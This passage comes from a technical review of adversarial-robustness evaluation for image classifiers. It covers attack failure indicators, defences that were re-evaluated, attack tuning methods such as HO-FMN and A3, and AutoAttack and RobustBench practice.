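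Selecting images in different ways can cause larger errors. DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for the LLC attack and 16.3% for a stronger variant, ILLC, against the same defence. As Carlini points out, the first figure covers only the 134 of 1,000 images on which LLC had already fooled an undefended network, while the second covers all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

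Attacking only correctly classified images also means that each model is tested on a different set of images. Huang and colleagues started with 994 images for every network, but the number classified correctly ranged from 851 to 975. These differences are too small to explain the reversal between ConvNeXt-Small and ResNet-18. Even if the counts for these two networks were the least favourable in that range, ResNet-18 would have a robust accuracy of at least 32% over all 994 images after 100 steps, and ConvNeXt-Small at most 28%.

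Accuracies measured with the same attack at different distance thresholds are different quantities, so the ranking of two models can reverse when the threshold changes, even if the attack is perfect. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared their own model with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model had the higher accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 0.3, but a version of their own model did at 0.35. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the usual threshold shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in an L2 ranking.

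A threshold can also be too large to distinguish the models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), switching to AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks, reduced the mean robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.64. The study takes this drop as a sign that AutoAttack does not suit its benchmark. A smaller threshold or a median distance would be better than a weaker attack, because either can separate fragile models without adding to the gap.

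### Looking for a large gap

Since we can't calculate G for most networks, the practical alternative is to look for signs that it is large. The 2019 guidelines suggest several checks that suit minimum-norm attacks:

- Double the number of iterations and see whether the result improves.
- Start from random points near the image at least once, preferably from ten or more. This can reduce the distance by about 10%.
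- Remove any distance limit and confirm that the attack succeeds on every image.
- Compare gradient-based attacks with attacks that use only labels. If HSJA often finds closer examples than C&W, the gradients are probably misleading.
- Combine the attacks image by image. If one attack fools a model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and another only on image 3, the stronger attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 25%.

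An attack can pass a check and still have a large gap. In Vigouroux and Picard's test of L2 DeepFool, increasing the steps from 50 to 200 changed little, but increasing them to 1,000 made a large difference. More iterations don't help if C&W has settled in a local minimum. Carlini and colleagues say their checks are neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following the list mechanically.

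Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned similar advice into six automatic warnings:

| Warning | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | Random changes with an L2 length of up to 0.001 alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over many random variants |
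| Silent success | The returned image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss function |

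Pintor and colleagues designed these warnings for attacks that minimise a loss within a fixed distance. For C&W, an evaluator could track the best distance instead of the loss. The gradient warning does not apply to HSJA, but unstable predictions can ruin its boundary search. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of warnings does not prove that a model is robust.

The unconstrained test raised a warning for all six published defences taken from a benchmark or their authors' code. The attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. These failures show that the attack needs fixing, but not how far accuracy at the original threshold would fall once it is fixed.

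### Rankings that changed after re-evaluation

Pintor and colleagues also repeated flawed evaluations of published defences and repaired the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per model at an L-infinity distance of about 8/255:

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% |
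| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 48% | no repair needed |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |

Three defences appeared more robust than adversarial training but proved far less robust once the attacks worked properly. Some of the original evaluations used too few steps. The attack on the ensemble took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.03, just short of the allowed 0.031. With 100 steps, it succeeded on every image. A common minimum number of steps would have prevented that mistake.

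Adding steps was not enough to fix the attack on k-winners-take-all, so Pintor and colleagues also averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image and had the attack return the best result it found. Two warnings remained, so the true accuracy may be lower than the measured 9%. On the detector, accuracy was still 68% under one version of AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, but 3% under a version with a different loss function.

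One of the flawed evaluations used DeepFool to test a defence that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The compression prevented the program from computing gradients, so the original researchers ran DeepFool on the network without it and passed the resulting images to the defended model. In Pintor and colleagues' reconstruction, accuracy stayed at 74%. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so a slight difference between the two models can restore the correct label. An attack that approximated the compression and was designed to produce confident errors reduced accuracy to about 1%.

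DEEPSEC tested all its defences on the same adversarial examples, which it had made for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, it rated a defence called NAT the most secure on average. Carlini notes that NAT had been less accurate than Madry and colleagues' adversarial training under direct attack in every norm. DEEPSEC had also trained its version of Madry and colleagues' defence incorrectly, with too small a network and 20 passes through the training data instead of 83, so it is unclear how much the shared examples and the faulty training each contributed to NAT's higher rating.

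An attack that adds nothing on one set of models can greatly lower the measured accuracy on another. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out the FAB attack because FAB was much weaker than the other attacks on the paper's models. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), one defence kept 32.32% accuracy under its original attack and 8.16% under AutoPGD, but only 0.71% under FAB.

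Carlini and colleagues advise comparing new results with an older defence's re-evaluated accuracy. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use the 80%. The corrections vary greatly in size. Brendel and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 defence that fell from a claimed 47.04% to 44.71%, and an ImageNet defence that fell from 27.9% to 0.6%.

Using the corrected figures is right, but it can favour the newest model. Several groups may have spent years attacking an older defence, while the new model has been attacked only by its developers. The new model's number is then likely to overstate robustness by more than the older one's, so if it is also the higher number, the ranking may be wrong.

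## Tuning the attack to each model, and attacks with fixed settings

To limit the attack gap, an evaluator can search for the settings that work best on each model or run a standard set of strong attacks with fixed settings, rather than copy old defaults, which does not limit it. The two approaches give nearly the same robust accuracy on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On unusual defences, the fixed set can be wrong by tens of percentage points, and a search helps only if it includes the right kind of attack.

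### Searching for settings with HO-FMN

Mura and colleagues tune FMN, a minimum-norm attack that moves the image along the gradient of a loss function and adjusts the allowed size of the change much as DDN does. Their method, HO-FMN, varies three parts of the attack:

- **The loss function:** cross-entropy (the usual training loss), the difference between two logits that C&W also uses, or the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a version that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
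- **The optimiser:** plain gradient descent, Adam, or AdaMax, a variant of Adam.
- **The step-size schedule:** a smooth decrease, or a cut for each image whose loss stops improving. Only gradient descent uses a schedule, which leaves 12 combinations.

For each combination, the method uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the numerical settings, such as the learning rate and momentum, that give the smallest median L-infinity distance. It tries eight settings spread over the allowed ranges, then fits a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next 24 trials use settings where the predicted distance is small or the uncertainty is large. This takes far fewer trials than a full grid.

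Mura and colleagues tuned on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 ImageNet images, then ran the final attacks on 1,000 other images from the same dataset. They tested nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, all trained to be robust. With the combination that ranked first during tuning, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower than with FMN's original version. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 74.4% to 72.4% for the most robust model and from 63.5% to 59.6% for the least robust. The original settings overstated the robustness of the nine models by similar amounts, and the models' order did not change.

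Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN did better than APGD, the fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size, on all but two of the CIFAR-10 models, but they count the best of three tuned combinations. The comparison is closer with the top-ranked combination alone, which beat the better of two APGD versions on four models, tied on one and lost on four. It beat both versions on all three ImageNet models.

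A wider search range might also have produced a stronger attack on one ImageNet model, where the selected learning rate and momentum were the highest allowed. On CIFAR-10, gradient descent with the smooth schedule and the DLR loss ranked among the top three combinations on every model and first on six. A search can therefore suggest better defaults, although the best learning rate for this combination still varied tenfold between models.

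### Searching over whole attacks

Sometimes an evaluator has to change more than the settings. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A3, a program that chooses the attack and the loss function as well as the settings. It can remove a layer that blocks gradients, or replace that layer with a smooth substitute when calculating them. A3 tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate is left. It then searches for a second attack on the images where the first failed, and a third on those where both failed.

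The eight available attacks include C&W and DeepFool but not HSJA. For C&W, A3 tries 5 to 25 search steps, 20 to 200 iterations per step and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. The longest of these runs has 5,000 iterations, compared with 90,000 in Carlini's program. A3 does not vary C&W's initial constant or DeepFool's step cap and overshoot. Its results therefore give little indication of how well a fully tuned C&W or DeepFool would do.

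Yao and colleagues measured how much library default settings weaken attacks on nine defences. They ran C&W, DeepFool, the one-step attack FGSM and PGD, which takes gradient steps of fixed length and cuts the change back to the allowed size after each one. The best tuned attack left robust accuracy 5.5 points lower on average than the best attack at default settings. The largest drop was from 35.0% to 17.3%. On a defensively distilled network, C&W was the best of the four with and without tuning, and tuning lowered robust accuracy only from 6.9% to 6.6%.

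They also compared A3 with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks described below, on 24 defences:

- On ten of them, A3 found a robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points lower. The largest difference was on a defence that rejects suspicious images. AutoAttack gave 77.6%, while A3 gave 39.5% with three attacks in sequence and 26.9% with eight.
- On five leading adversarially trained networks, the two results differed by less than 0.1 points.

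Computing time also limited the search. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack gave 64.9% and A3 gave 63.6% with its usual time limit. When each attack could spend 30 seconds per image, A3 gave 17.7%, but that attack took 38 hours to run, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

### Attacks built by hand

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Most of the original articles had already included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues built stronger ones and circumvented all 13 defences. Three cases show what tuning alone would have missed:

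- **Jumpy outputs.** To get past the disrupted gradients of a k-winners-take-all network, Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly changed copies of the image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.
- **A noise test.** One defence adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. Noise disturbs C&W's adversarial examples too much and PGD's too little. An attack that copied the logits of a natural image from another class reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.
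- **Compression.** Another defence compresses the image to remove changes to a few pixels. Once the attack included the compression step, Carlini and Wagner's L0 method needed a median change of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network.

A better learning rate would not have helped C&W pass the noise test, because a smaller perturbation is no less sensitive to noise. But in the compression case, the old attack worked once it targeted the whole defence.

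A3 partly automates adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate them is too strong. On one detector that they had reduced to 0% by hand, A3 reached 3.07% without their specific technique. But A3 combines existing methods and cannot find an attack outside its collection.

### How AutoAttack avoids tuning

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would work on new defences without any choices by the user. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

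1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary, as DeepFool does. It also tries nine target labels, with 100 iterations each.
4. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses the network's scores but no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries.

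An image counts as robust only if all four fail within the chosen distance ε.

APGD needs no step size from the user because it adjusts the size as it runs. It starts with a step size of 2ε and, in a run of 100 iterations, checks whether to reduce it after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the last check left the size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. With ε = 8/255, the step size falls from 16/255 to 0.0625/255 if all eight checks halve it. This lets the attack explore the allowed region with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones.

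Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models, and with the DLR loss, on 35. The choice of loss could matter much more than the step size. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.7%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%. The network's large logits made most of the cross-entropy gradient vanish, the same problem that defensive distillation had caused.

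AutoAttack still has settings, such as the 75% threshold and the number of queries, but Croce and Hein chose them once and kept them for every model. The results support that choice. For all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original articles reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. The exception differed by 0.03 points.

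The variety of attacks is as important as the step-size rule. On its worst model, APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best of the four attacks, Square Attack was 70 points behind, FAB 59 and targeted APGD less than 12. At least one attack worked well on each model, even when others failed completely. Croce and Hein present the set as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

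### RobustBench and the models AutoAttack misjudges

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack. They run AutoAttack themselves on the submitted models, at standard distances such as 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

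AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule came from a k-winners-take-all network for which AutoAttack reported a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%. AutoAttack gained automatic checks in September 2021 for cases in which the standard version may be unsuitable.

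The warning can miss a problem if Square Attack also fails. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that gradient-free attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles whose member networks mask their gradients.

For this reason, the ranking lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the two figures differ by more than half a point for only four of 99 entries. However, they may agree only because nobody has tried a stronger attack. Some of the differences change which of two networks appears more robust. The table shows four networks to which researchers added a component intended to improve robustness. The third row comes from the CIFAR-100 list.

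| Added component and original network | Original, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

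Each component made its network more robust as measured with AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks, accuracy was lower with the component than without it. For MeanSparse, which filters small variations inside the network, the stronger attack was APGD with a smooth substitute for the filter's gradient. For the Neural ODE block, adding adversarial examples made on the original network was enough. The list marks the Neural ODE result as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse results.

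Identical settings therefore gave the wrong order in all four cases, even though the settings were strong and Croce and colleagues ran the attacks themselves. The added component changed the attack gap. A researcher who introduces a new component should design at least one attack for it, even if AutoAttack prints no warning.

### What the extra work buys

Much of AutoAttack's running time goes to attacks that find no additional adversarial examples for most models. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, removed its parts one at a time and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a WideResNet-28-10 in L-infinity, the two APGD versions succeeded on 32.2% of images in nine minutes. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the time to 41 minutes but produced no further adversarial examples.

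On a network with misleading gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that the later attacks are mostly unnecessary on standard robust models, but an evaluator does not know in advance whether a new model's gradients are reliable. Running Square Attack on only some of the surviving images would reduce computation without omitting the check entirely.

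The search itself takes time. In a test with 128 images per trial, HO-FMN took 263 seconds to tune one combination, so tuning all 12 at that speed would take about 53 minutes. A3's search for attacks took 9 to 13 hours on each of the five leading networks and improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points. The same effort makes much more sense for an unfamiliar defence.

What an attack returns also affects how long it takes to measure distances, since FMN returns a distance for each image and AutoAttack does not. To obtain distances from APGD, Mura and colleagues ran it five times with different limits, halving the search range each time. This took 18 to 20 seconds for 128 images, compared with about five seconds for the tuned FMN, excluding tuning time. The median distance was 0.054 for APGD and 0.053 for FMN. That difference is smaller than the precision of the APGD search, which can locate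 a distance only to within about 0.004, so FMN's advantage here was speed.

AutoAttack is easier to repeat because its version, the model, the images, the norm and ε specify nearly everything. In Melis and colleagues' tests, switching random starts and averaging on or off changed the final success rate by at most half a percentage point. Repeating A3's search usually changed its results by a few tenths of a percentage point, but the search can select different attacks each time. Researchers who tune attacks should therefore publish the chosen settings and the details of the search, including its ranges, number of trials, images and random seeds.

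For a fair comparison, both models should get the same search for attack settings, because a model that gets 500 trials will tend to look less robust than one that gets ten. The settings it finds can differ between models.

### Overfitting to the tuning images

A search can find settings that work better on the tuning images than on others. The final bound is then looser on new images but still valid, so the model may look more robust than it is, but not less.

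An evaluator can even safely tune the attack and report results on the same images, provided that every trial uses all of them. Measured robust accuracy cannot fall below its true value on those images, however many settings the evaluator tries. It then differs from the true value for all images only because of sampling error and because the attack may still miss some adversarial examples.

If each trial uses different images, the lowest robust accuracy may reflect an unusually fragile batch rather than better settings. Mura and colleagues divided their 4,096 CIFAR-10 images into 32 batches and ran 32 trials, which suggests that each trial had its own batch. With 128 images per batch and a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, more than the benefit of tuning in their study. They avoided this problem in the final results by using separate test images, but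 noise may still have led the search to a poor setting.

Comparing attacks also requires tuning them on images separate from the test images, because an attack that gets 32 attempts on the test images has an unfair advantage over one that gets a single attempt. Extra attempts are welcome, though, when the goal is to estimate a model's robustness.

### A reference run and a tuned run

An evaluator can combine the benefits of published settings and tuning by doing two runs. The reference run uses a published setting exactly, including its code version. The tuned run uses the best settings from a stated search, or a different attack. For each image, the evaluator checks both results on the complete, unchanged model, discards any invalid ones and keeps the smaller distance.

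For C&W, a hyperparameter search would vary the initial constant, the learning rate and how iterations are divided among the binary search steps. For DeepFool, it would mainly raise the cap on steps, though switching to a different attack would reduce the size of the perturbations more. For HSJA, it would vary how a fixed total of queries is divided among iterations.

The badly set attack on five images in the first section can serve as a reference run. Suppose that a tuned attack gives these distances:

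| Image | Reference run | Tuned run | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| E | none | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| **Median** | **0.70** | **0.65** | **0.60** |
| **Robust accuracy at 0.7** | **40%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 40% at a distance of 0.7, but the two runs fail on different images. Together they give 20%, which is the true value in this example. Keeping only the run with the lower median would miss this improvement.

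The evaluator should report all three columns. The reference run can be compared with older studies that used the same procedure, and the last column gives the best estimate of robustness. The difference between the two shows how much the extra work improved on the reference run. If that difference is 5% on one model and 50% on another, comparing the models on the reference settings alone is unreliable.

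Evaluators can add AutoAttack to the combination, but it provides less information about distance. APGD searches for any misclassified image within ε of the original and does not minimize the distance. A success at ε = 0.5 shows that the smallest distance is at most 0.5, even if it is actually 0.1.

This procedure works best when the evaluator can attack both models again. Croce and colleagues made this easier by publishing a collection of more than 80 robust networks. On the project page, the RobustBench maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and ask for the best known accuracy of each model. If an older model is no longer available, the evaluator can use only its reference result in the comparison, and its attack gap remains unknown.

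### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become the usual main test of image classifiers' accuracy under attack at a fixed distance. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model at several L-infinity distances, citing its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks.

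Researchers sometimes change the standard set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, uses a shortened set, and results from a shortened set are not interchangeable with those from the full one.

Some studies of the attacks themselves still use C&W and DeepFool as their main evidence. In 2025, Grindstaff and colleagues tested a C&W variant, and Duda and colleagues proposed an improvement to DeepFool. In evaluations of new defences, the two attacks now make more sense as secondary checks or as reference runs for comparison with older results. HSJA still has a separate use because it needs only labels, whereas AutoAttack needs gradients and scores. Evaluators can use HSJA to test a service that returns only labels, or to detect misleading gradients in a model they can fully inspect.
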